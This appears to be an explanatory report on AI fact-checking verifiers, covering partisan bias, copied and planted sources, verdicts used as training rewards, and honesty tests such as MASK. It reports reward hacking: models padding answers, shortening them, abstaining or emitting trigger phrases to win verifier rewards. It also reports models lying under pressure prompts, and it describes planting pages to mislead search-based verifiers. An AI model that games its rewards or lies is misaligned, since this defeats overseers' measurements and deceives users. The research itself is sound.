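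The result doesn't show that truth leans left, or that the datasets do. The reward models were trained on statements about science and famous people, then scored political opinions, many of which are neither true nor false. GPT-3.5 wrote the opinions, and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like facts. The 12 combinations also shared a base model and a set of test statements, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments.

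The lean may have come from Pythia itself. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that their values differed depending on which language model they were built from. Their study does not repeat or refute the earlier experiment, which appears not to have been directly replicated. A good replication would train several base models on the same facts, measure their lean before and after training, and use political statements written by people. Larger, newer models would also be worth testing, since the largest Pythia model in the experiment had only 6.9 billion parameters.

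### Why Republicans get more negative ratings

Fact-checkers, volunteers and AI bots in the US all rate claims by Republicans false more often than claims by Democrats. *Zero Lies!* (2026), an article by the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 PolitiFact rated 22 of 32 statements by Republican officials Mostly False or worse, and none of 11 by Democratic officials. PolitiFact's response to such criticism is that it checks inaccurate statements regardless of party and doesn't try to balance the numbers.

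The counts alone can't settle the argument, because three different explanations would all produce them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Republicans make more false claims | A politically balanced panel rates a random sample of claims without knowing who made them |
| Fact-checkers select weaker claims by Republicans | A comparison of the claims they checked with all those they could have checked |
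| Raters judge Republicans more harshly | Raters judge the same claim with the party label switched |

Greene and colleagues tested one kind of selection bias and found no evidence that PolitiFact checked Republicans in Congress more often than Democrats. After accounting for prominence and other factors, they estimated a difference of 0.03 extra checks per Republican per year, compared with an average of 0.38 checks per member. The margin of error extends to 0.16 extra checks, so a moderate difference is still possible. They didn't test whether PolitiFact chose weaker statements by Republicans or rated them more harshly.

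Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues addressed rater bias in a study of the 2020 election. According to MIT Sloan, they had eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate 60 news sites. By either set of ratings, Twitter users who posted Trump hashtags shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as those who posted Biden hashtags. The difference remained even when only Republicans rated the sites, so bias among fact-checkers can't explain it. But the raters judged whole sites, so the study doesn't show that the particular stories people shared were false.

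Community Notes, X's system of volunteer notes on individual posts, accepts a note only if users who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Among the 19,569 accepted notes, 2.3 times as many concerned posts by Republicans as posts by Democrats. Other ways of inferring a user's party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of posts on X, so posting volume doesn't explain the difference.

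The ratio of 2.3 combines two differences. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and the system accepted 10.4 percent of those notes, compared with 6.8 percent of the notes on Democrats' posts. A surplus of Democratic volunteers could explain the first difference but not easily the second, because if Democrats were proposing many unfair notes, we would expect notes on Republicans' posts to fail more often.

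This is good evidence against simple rater bias, but *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* points out that participants choose to take part and may not represent X's users politically. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the software also blocks notes whose early ratings divide sharply along ideological lines. The accepted notes therefore over-represent errors that both sides recognise and reveal little about claims the parties dispute.

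Crowd ratings of political statements also provide some evidence that expert raters are not much harsher on Republicans. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compared crowd workers' ratings with those of experts and found no sign that a worker's errors depended on whether they shared the speaker's politics. The errors were also similar, on average, for statements by Republicans and Democrats. If the experts had been much harsher on Republicans, the crowd should have looked more generous towards them.

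The verdicts of AI bots add less evidence. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts by Republicans inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats, but the two bots agreed on only 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated. Users from both parties were also more likely to ask about Republicans' posts, so they may have selected different kinds of posts from each party. The bots can also read fact-checkers' articles, so their verdicts are not independent of the fact-checkers' verdicts.

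The evidence suggests that Republicans on X really did share more misleading material between 2020 and 2024. It doesn't show that any particular fact-checker is fair, and it may not apply to other countries or periods.

A verifier can flag one party more often without being biased. Suppose 10 percent of one party's claims and 20 percent of the other's are false. If a verifier catches 90 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones for both parties, it will flag 18 percent of the first party's claims and 26 percent of the second's. To test for bias, a developer should compare how often the verifier wrongly flags each party's true claims and how often it misses each party's false ones. This requires gold labels that both sides would accept, so the test is most convincing for settled facts.

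### Copied and planted evidence

Sources that agree may share one origin. Newspapers reprint the same agency report, websites copy Wikipedia, and fact-checkers cite one another. A verifier that counts each page as independent evidence will be too confident in its verdict.

Suppose that pages of a certain kind support 80 percent of the true claims they discuss and 20 percent of the false ones, and that a claim is initially as likely to be true as false. One supporting page raises the probability that it is true to 80 percent. Three supporting pages raise it to 98 percent if they are independent, but only to 80 percent if two of them copied the third. In the second case, an independent and equally reliable page that contradicts the claim should lower the probability to 50 percent, but a verifier that treated all four pages as independent would put it at 94 percent.

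Partial copying has a milder effect. If a verifier averages the estimates of *n* equally reliable pages, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the pages are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten pages are worth 1.8 independent pages, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two. CoVer, which adds up the quality scores on each side, makes no such correction, so copying a weak page enough times could reverse its verdict.

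AI makes copies harder to recognise, because a model can rewrite one article in a hundred ways. It can also create a loop in which a chatbot invents a fact, someone publishes the answer, and a verifier later cites that page as support when another model repeats the claim. Chatbots repeat enough falsehoods to make this plausible. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time in January. NewsGuard used ten false claims that were already spreading online, so the figure isn't the chatbots' error rate on ordinary questions. It also doesn't measure how often verifiers cite a chatbot's falsehood as evidence.

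A propagandist can create the same problem deliberately by publishing many pages for search engines and chatbots to find. This should work best on subjects that few others have written about, such as an obscure official or an event from an hour ago, because the planted pages may be all that the search returns. The 28 percent figure doesn't measure this either, because a chatbot can repeat a false claim without having read a planted page.

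Good sources can produce circular evidence too. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Grok citing professional fact-checkers, including the site Factnameh, when users asked about wartime images. These citations help users, but if researchers test Grok against Factnameh's ratings, agreement may show only that Grok found those ratings.

Full Fact avoids part of this problem by asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about a claim just before it publishes its own article. The chatbots made multiple errors, such as wrongly placing footage in Iran or Israel. The chatbots could still have retrieved another outlet's check, so a stricter test would also remove any page that repeats or cites an existing verdict.

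The same precaution would help in ordinary use. Before weighing the evidence, a verifier could trace each page to its origin and count pages that share an origin as one source. When it can't find the origin, it should not become more certain because of the number of pages.

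## What happens when the verdict becomes a training reward

When developers use a verifier's verdict as a reward, training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the verifier wrongly accepted. The harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### From preference pairs to online training

An early approach was to rank a model's answers by their verdicts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had a small Llama model write ten short biographies per person and six answers per medical question. They scored every answer with FActScore, paired answers to the same prompt (up to 45 pairs for ten biographies), and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected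 ones less likely.

The method needs no human labels, which are expensive. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate of about nine minutes for a professional to check one biography, and a cost of about $2,000 to check 505.

After training on these pairs, Llama 2 averaged 2.8 errors and 19.3 correct facts per biography, compared with 6.5 errors and 13.5 correct facts after ordinary fine-tuning. But FActScore also produced the test results, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to write claims that FActScore tends to score as correct. In 100 comparisons of fluency, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on FActScore to the ordinary fine-tuned one only 33 times. The method also depends on good reference texts, so Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages.

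DPO uses answers that the researchers collect before training, and these become less typical of the model as it changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training and the verifier scores each one. GRPO, a popular version, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and it would do the same if every score were 0.1 higher.

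### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Factual precision alone makes a poor reward, because an answer with one correct fact scores as well as an answer with 50. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how models at Meta exploited this by writing shorter, less detailed answers.

Models also drifted off topic. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered information on immigration law and listed many correct facts about it. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and score well on both precision and detail.

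The Meta team therefore designed a reward with three parts. If VeriScore supports *F* of an answer's *T* claims, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first part is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. *B* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

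With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the first two parts have these values for a short, flawless answer and a long one with ten unsupported claims.

| | 5 of 5 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision part | 5/6 = 0.833 | 40/51 = 0.784 |
| Detail part | 0.1 × log 6 = 0.179 | 0.1 × log 41 = 0.371 |
| Total | 1.013 | 1.156 |

The long answer gets the higher reward, although a fifth of its claims failed verification. The short answer would get the higher reward if λ were below about 0.026. Even with λ = 0, the formula gives slightly more reward to longer answers of equal precision: an answer with 5 of 5 claims supported gets 0.83, and one with 50 of 50 gets 0.98.

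Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward. The next table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
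| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the win rate fell, probably because some of the facts were less relevant. Answers lost detail in an earlier stage of training, when the team fine-tuned the model on its most precise answers and supported claims dropped to 17.5. Adding a reward for detail produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true general statements.

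The main model's reward combined precision and quality, with λ = 0. Its precision rose by 23.1 points, it made 23 percent more supported claims, and GPT-4o slightly preferred its answers. A DPO model reached almost the same precision, 67.8 percent, but GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 37.8 percent of comparisons. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test scores, though with different underlying models, so any errors the two versions share would have inflated the gain.

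*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce this result. It retrained five systems, including Meta's, and reproduced none in full. In the rerun, Meta's reward raised precision by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on more general prompts, and the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth. This is weak evidence against the original result, because the rerun used a tenth as many training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

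The same study found other ways a model can earn a reward without becoming more accurate. FAITH, a method built around questions with short known answers, produced a model that averaged 0.6 claims when asked for a biography. That model had the highest precision on the task, 37 percent compared with 35 percent for the original model. A model released with another method, KnowRL, declined most of the questions in SimpleQA. Its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, largely because the score excluded declined questions.

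### A reward for having no contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tried a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside eight passages instead of splitting it into claims. The passages come from web pages that the researchers collected in advance for each prompt.

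They compared this binary reward with a continuous one based on VeriScore, starting from the same model, Qwen3-8B.

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of open-ended answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

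In biographies, the binary reward cut the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped incorrect claims. On short questions, it improved largely by saying "I don't know" more often, which also earns a reward of 1.

The binary reward's advantage on AlpacaEval is harder to interpret. The comparison seems to have used VeriScore without Meta's reward for quality, and Meta had already found that rewarding precision alone made answers less helpful. The Washington team also stopped training whenever any general benchmark fell by more than 10 percent, which helps explain why the binary model kept its skills. But the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score still fell by 23 percent, so it is unclear how they applied this rule to that model.

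Changing the details of the reward opened new loopholes. When the reward was the share of claims that nothing contradicted, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the reward was the verifier's accuracy rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the style that the verifier rated higher.

A model can exploit the binary reward too. Online training usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. In one comparison, the model earned the binary reward by writing very short answers when β was 0.001, but not when β was 0.003.

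Short answers are more likely to earn the reward when a single detected error forfeits all of it. Suppose 4 percent of a model's claims are false, the verifier catches 90 percent of those, and the errors are independent. Each claim then has a 3.6 percent chance of being false and caught, so an answer with five claims passes 83 percent of the time (0.964⁵) and one with 50 claims passes 16 percent of the time. False flags also penalize long answers. If the verifier wrongly flags 1 percent of true claims as contradicted, a flawless answer with 50 claims fails about 39 percent of the time.

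The binary reward also gives the full score to a falsehood that no document contradicts. If a model invents a story about how a village baker learned a recipe, the search will probably find nothing about it, and the answer will get the same reward as a true one. A model could therefore learn to replace easily caught errors with ones that are hard to check.

This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale in the experiment. The test was stricter than the reward because it counted unsupported claims as wrong, and the share of those fell too. But the test prompts were about people and other subjects for which the researchers had reference documents, so the model had few chances to invent things nobody had written about.

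### How verifier errors change the incentive

A short derivation shows which errors matter. Suppose a claim is true with probability *p*, and the verifier passes true claims at rate *t* and false ones at rate *f*. (In the earlier calculation about false flags, *f* was the share of true claims wrongly flagged, which here is 1 − *t*.) If a claim earns 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, its expected reward is

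$$tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p$$

If *t* and *f* are the same for every claim and *t* is larger, a claim that is more likely to be true has a higher expected reward. Verifier errors only weaken this signal. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.10 to the expected reward with a perfect verifier, and 0.08 with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. If *t* equals *f*, the verdicts carry no information, and if *t* is smaller than *f*, the reward favours false claims.

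*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* provides data for a rough estimate of *t* and *f*. Two of its authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. If these figures hold for the original model's biographies, where VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 out of 27.6 claims, then *t* is about 0.68 and *f* about 0.03, so VeriScore would reject about a third of good claims while accepting few bad ones.

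The effect of the reward changes if the verifier's error rates depend on the topic. Suppose a user asks about a senator, and the model can fill its answer with claims about the senator's voting record or childhood. The verifier has good evidence about the votes but accepts claims about the childhood too easily.

| | Voting record | Childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim is true (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
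| True claims that pass (*t*) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False claims that pass (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Expected reward | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.59 | 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.65 |

Training would push the model towards telling childhood stories, even though its claims about votes are more often true. A childhood story would need only a 30 percent chance of being true to earn a reward of 0.59. Within each topic, true claims still earn more than false ones, so a developer who tested the verifier on one topic at a time would miss this problem.

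This reversal matters most for open-ended prompts. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so lax checking on one topic can't draw the model away from a question about another. But a prompt such as "Tell me about this senator" lets the model choose what to say, as do most prompts that call for long answers.

### Random and systematic errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied the effect of random verifier errors in a simplified model of GRPO. If *t* is greater than *f*, wrong answers gradually disappear, so the errors affect only the speed of learning. If *t* and *f* are equal, the model drifts, and if *t* is smaller, wrong answers take over. Even when *t* is greater, the errors can slow learning a lot. Late in training, ten times as much training with a perfect verifier leaves a hundredth as many wrong answers. If the verifier rejects some right answers, the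 same increase leaves a tenth as many.

Experiments with programming tasks are broadly consistent with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score was 0.89 when verdicts were wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction and 0.87 when they were wrong 30 percent of the time. However, purely random verdicts still gave a best score of 0.78, so much of the result seems to reflect what the model could already do. Slow learning can also produce a worse model, because training has to end. In Rad and colleagues' experiments with *t* − *f* = 0.3, final scores were 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 for correct verdicts.

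Those figures for final scores come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a model can learn to trigger may stall training or ruin the model. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

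Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference directly using sums with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered the verifier to also accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64 percent instead of reaching 86 percent. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like Python code and make up the output, and its accuracy fell below 1 percent.

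The outcome depended on how often the model already used the word and whether answers containing it tended to be right. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Training could collapse even when the verifier passed very few wrong answers at first, because the model learned to produce more of the wrong answers that passed.

Rejecting right answers did less damage than accepting wrong ones. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to give correct answers in Chinese. But if a verifier rejected every answer about a subject, the model would get no useful training signal on that subject. Factual verifiers could have this problem with subjects that their sources cover poorly.

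Real verifiers also make errors that models can exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that tended to approve answers opening with stock phrases about reasoning. A model trained against this judge produced only "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs.

Systematic errors in a training reward don't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies a real set of programming tests whose errors recur on particular tasks rather than occurring at random. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests of this kind raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The model seems to have received credit for some wrong programs without learning a general way to exploit the tests.

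Fact-checking is easier to game than these programming tests in at least one way, because the same trick, padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements, works across many questions. This padding appeared in both the Meta and Washington experiments.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers from errors by the program that compares a model's answer with the reference. It describes the program's errors as often fixable engineering issues. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers replaced correct reference answers to mathematical problems with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

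A fact-checking verifier that shares the model's mistake would reward that mistake every time and treat correct answers as errors, and better software wouldn't fix this.

### Discounting doubtful verdicts

A developer who knows how often a verifier accepts false claims and rejects true ones can adjust the rewards to compensate. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from this adjustment in one set of tests with real verifiers. But the method assumes one error rate for all true claims and another for all false ones. It failed on wrong answers that the model itself produced, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

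Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, instead estimate how reliable each verdict is. Their system splits the model's reasoning into factual claims, and a verifier gives each one a score between −1 and 1. It then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and scores the claim again. If the two scores differ by Δ, the verdict gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - 0.16)/0.2}}$$

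For example, suppose two claims each score 0.8. Removing the key evidence sentence lowers the first score to −0.4, so Δ is 1.2 and the weight is 0.99. Removing it for the second claim lowers the score only to 0.76, so the weight is 0.35. The first claim contributes about 0.80 to the reward and the second 0.28, because the verdict on the second apparently didn't depend on the removed sentence. A verdict that doesn't change still has a weight of 0.31.

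The idea resembles the test by Deng and colleagues, who deleted the evidence a verifier cited to see whether its verdict changed. In a small pilot with three verifiers, Xie and colleagues found that verdicts were more often right when they depended more on the key sentence. FARCA also applies each verdict only to the words that express the claim, so a false claim need not lower the reward for a true one in the same sentence.

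On four tests of factual accuracy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with FARCA averaged 25.4, compared with 23.6 for the best earlier method. Without the reliability weights, it averaged 24.4. A one-point difference between small models could easily be partly due to chance. The training data came with relevant Wikipedia passages, so the experiment doesn't show how well the weights would work with a web search.

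A more direct remedy is to mix in verdicts from a source known to be right, which Egashira and colleagues tried in their arithmetic experiments. Using correct verdicts at one step in ten mostly restored learning where it had stalled, but preventing a collapse required them at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger word along with correct reasoning.

People would probably have to be the trusted source for facts. The arithmetic runs lasted up to 500 steps with 256 answers each, so checking one step in ten would cover up to 12,800 answers. At nine minutes per biography, this would take 1,920 hours and cost about $51,000 at the price Tian and colleagues cite. A large developer could afford that, but checking every second step would take five times as much work.

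Checking a verifier once before training isn't enough, because training will change the answers it evaluates. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. For long factual answers, developers should also measure both errors by topic, since an average could hide the reversal in the senator example.

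### When the verifier takes sides

If a verifier consistently favours one side of a contested claim, a model can learn that error. Economists disagree, for example, about whether high public debt slows growth. Suppose a model initially asserts each position half the time, and the verifier passes "debt slows growth" 60 percent of the time and the opposite claim 40 percent of the time. The expected reward is then 0.2 higher for saying that debt slows growth.

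In the long run, training that balances reward against the penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the original odds between two answers by

$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are their expected rewards. With β = 0.1, even odds become 7.4 to 1, so the model asserts the favoured position 88 percent of the time. With β = 0.05, the figure is 98 percent. The Washington team used values of 0.001 and 0.003, at which the model would end up on one side practically every time if training continued long enough. GRPO rescales the rewards, so its exact numbers would differ, but a mild lean in the verifier can still become a strong one in the model.

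This calculation doesn't use the evidence about debt, so the model would become just as one-sided whether the favoured position was slightly stronger than the other, slightly weaker or equally strong. If the verifier chose between the two sides at random with equal odds, its rewards would not, on average, push the model toward either.

Verifiers usually give the same verdict when they check a claim again, and Xu's tests showed that models often choose a side even when they have evidence for both. To find out whether these choices lean the same way across a whole topic, a developer could give the verifier both sides of many disputes in matching wording.

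In a rough parallel from the arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept wrong sums close to the right answer, which stalled learning. The models, especially OLMo, did worse when the verifier accepted only errors on one side of the right answer, even though this let through a smaller range of errors. The researchers think the one-sided reward pushed the models steadily towards overestimating or underestimating. The experiment shows how a bias can grow in training, but not how large it would be for contested claims, such as those about the effect of debt, which lack the known answer a sum has.

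The reward can also penalize a balanced answer. Suppose a model writes that some economists think debt slows growth and others think it doesn't. If the extractor drops the words about economists, the verifier receives two opposite claims and may support only one, which gives the answer a factual precision of 50 percent. An answer that states only the supported claim gets 100 percent. This penalty comes from how the system extracts and words the claims, since a verifier that checked whether economists disagree would support the balanced answer.

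A model may also learn to avoid the dispute. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 9/10 = 0.90 on the precision part of Meta's reward. Adding a claim about debt raises this to 10/11 = 0.91 if the claim passes and lowers it to 9/11 = 0.82 if it fails, so the extra claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 90 percent chance of passing. Without a strong reward for relevance, a model could learn to answer questions about debt with safe facts about when the government borrowed and how much.

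The remedies for doubtful verdicts are weaker here. FARCA gives a high weight to a verdict that depends on its evidence, even if that evidence is one-sided. If the verifier's only passage on debt comes from an economist on one side of the debate, removing it will change the score a great deal, and FARCA will treat the verdict as reliable.

A developer who adds human verdicts has to choose whose to use. The correct sums that rescued training in the arithmetic experiments were beyond dispute, but professional fact-checkers often disagree. If the developer corrected the verifier with only one fact-checker's verdicts, the model would learn that person's position on disputed claims.

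## What a check on accuracy can and cannot say about honesty

A model trained on a slanted verifier's verdicts may come to believe the position it asserts, or it may only learn which position is rewarded. A verifier would give it the same score either way, because it compares statements with sources, and no source records what a model believes.

### Belief and truth

A statement can match the model's belief, the facts, both or neither.

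| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model believes it | Honest and correct | Honest mistake |
| Model disbelieves it | Dishonest, but true by luck | Lie |

A perfect verifier can tell whether a statement is true, but not whether the model believes it. It flags both lies and honest mistakes, and it passes a statement that the model believes is false but that happens to be true. A car salesman makes this kind of statement if he says a car has never been repaired while believing it has, because another car's repair record was filed under it by mistake. When a model guesses, it has no settled belief either way, but stating the guess as a fact is still dishonest about how sure the model is.

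Accuracy can still be useful evidence of honesty. A capable model usually knows the answer to an ordinary question, so a wrong answer is somewhat suspicious. How suspicious depends on how likely the model was to know. Let *k* be the chance that the model's belief is correct, and ℓ the chance that it says something false despite knowing better. If a model with a false belief simply states it, the share of its false statements that are lies is

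$$\frac{k\ell}{k\ell + (1-k)}$$

The next table assumes that the model lies 1 percent of the time when it knows the answer.

| Chance that the model knows | False statements that are lies |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

The argument therefore works for questions such as who the 44th president was, and fails for obscure ones. It also requires a very accurate verifier. In the 99.9 percent case, if the verifier catches 90 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 1 percent of true ones, half of its flags are mistaken and only 45 percent of all its flags identify lies.

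The argument does not hold for contested claims, such as whether public debt slows growth. Nobody can say which belief counts as knowing the answer, so *k* has no agreed value. A verifier that refutes the model's claim about debt may only have found sources that take the opposing view. A model that considers the evidence balanced but asserts one position without qualification is being dishonest about its certainty, yet the verifier may well support the claim.

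### How MASK measures belief

The value of ℓ depends on whether the model has a reason to lie, and ordinary factual questions rarely give it one. For the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues wrote about 1,500 examples that do. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. A "pressure prompt" then puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some other goal. The prompt might be a request for a press statement that would look better with a different figure.

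The researchers also put the question to the model neutrally, three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Another model then extracts the answer from each response, counting vague wording such as "some people say" as no answer, and a program compares the results. With *S* for the statement under pressure, *B* for the belief and *T* for the truth, the two measures are:

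$$\text{Lie}: S \neq B \qquad\qquad \text{Inaccurate belief}: B \neq T$$

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so evading the question does not lower a model's score. Among ten prominent models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases.

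Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power generally had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). A developer who judged these models' honesty by their accuracy would probably have tended to favour the less honest ones.

Some of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring. Larger models more often gave consistent answers to the neutral questions, and the method can detect a lie only when the model has a belief. Suppose a small model has beliefs about half the propositions and lies on 60 percent of those, while a large model has beliefs about 90 percent and lies on 40 percent of those. The large model lies less often when it has a belief, but it lies on more of the propositions overall, 36 percent compared with 30 percent.

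The labels are also imperfect. The automated pipeline agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 86 percent of 150 examples. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside the situation that had created the pressure, whether it had just lied. Its replies matched the pipeline's labels in 84 percent of cases, which is good evidence that the method detects something the model itself can classify as lying.

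A verifier that read the pressured answers would catch many of these lies, since the most capable models had correct beliefs about more than 70 percent of the propositions. But it would fail on one type of pressure prompt, described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), that gives the model facts privately in its instructions and encourages it to tell the user something else. A web search can't find such facts, just as it couldn't find the used car's repair record.

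MASK leaves out subjective and widely debated propositions, so its results don't show how models behave on contested claims. But its test for a lie compares *S* with *B* and never uses *T*, so a researcher could check whether a model's answer about debt stays the same under pressure, even if economists never settle the question. For contested claims, this reverses the argument by Evans and colleagues that truth is easier to check than honesty. However, a model may have no stable belief about debt, or its belief may change because the pressure prompt contains a good argument. Because of the second problem, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that present "new evidence."

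### MASK scores in 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since the first tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The trend has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower MASK honesty rate for that model than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The new model was more likely to make false claims when instructed to in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. It described these claims as false in its written reasoning but made them anyway, partly on the grounds that they would do little harm.

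On a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the same model scored higher than every earlier Claude model except Mythos 5, and the difference between those two was within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at that result would have missed the decline in honesty under pressure.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 1.9 percent, up from 0.67 percent for Grok 4.5, but xAI changed the grading so that obvious role-play doesn't count as lying. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that in 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, above the company's own limit of 50 percent. Both the models and the grading may differ greatly.

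xAI's change is reasonable if the audience knows that the model is playing a part. If a system prompt that the user can't see tells the model to say the moon landing was faked, the user may well be deceived, even if the model regards its answer as role-play. A verifier would refute the claim in both cases.

### When it pays to abstain

A model under pressure may assert something it believes is false. More commonly, it asserts something it is unsure of, and the way developers score answers can encourage this.

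Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is more than zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 percent with a penalty of 3, and to 90 percent with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that most leaderboards apply no penalty, because they rank models by accuracy alone. It proposes penalising confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, and changing the main benchmarks rather than adding a few special ones.

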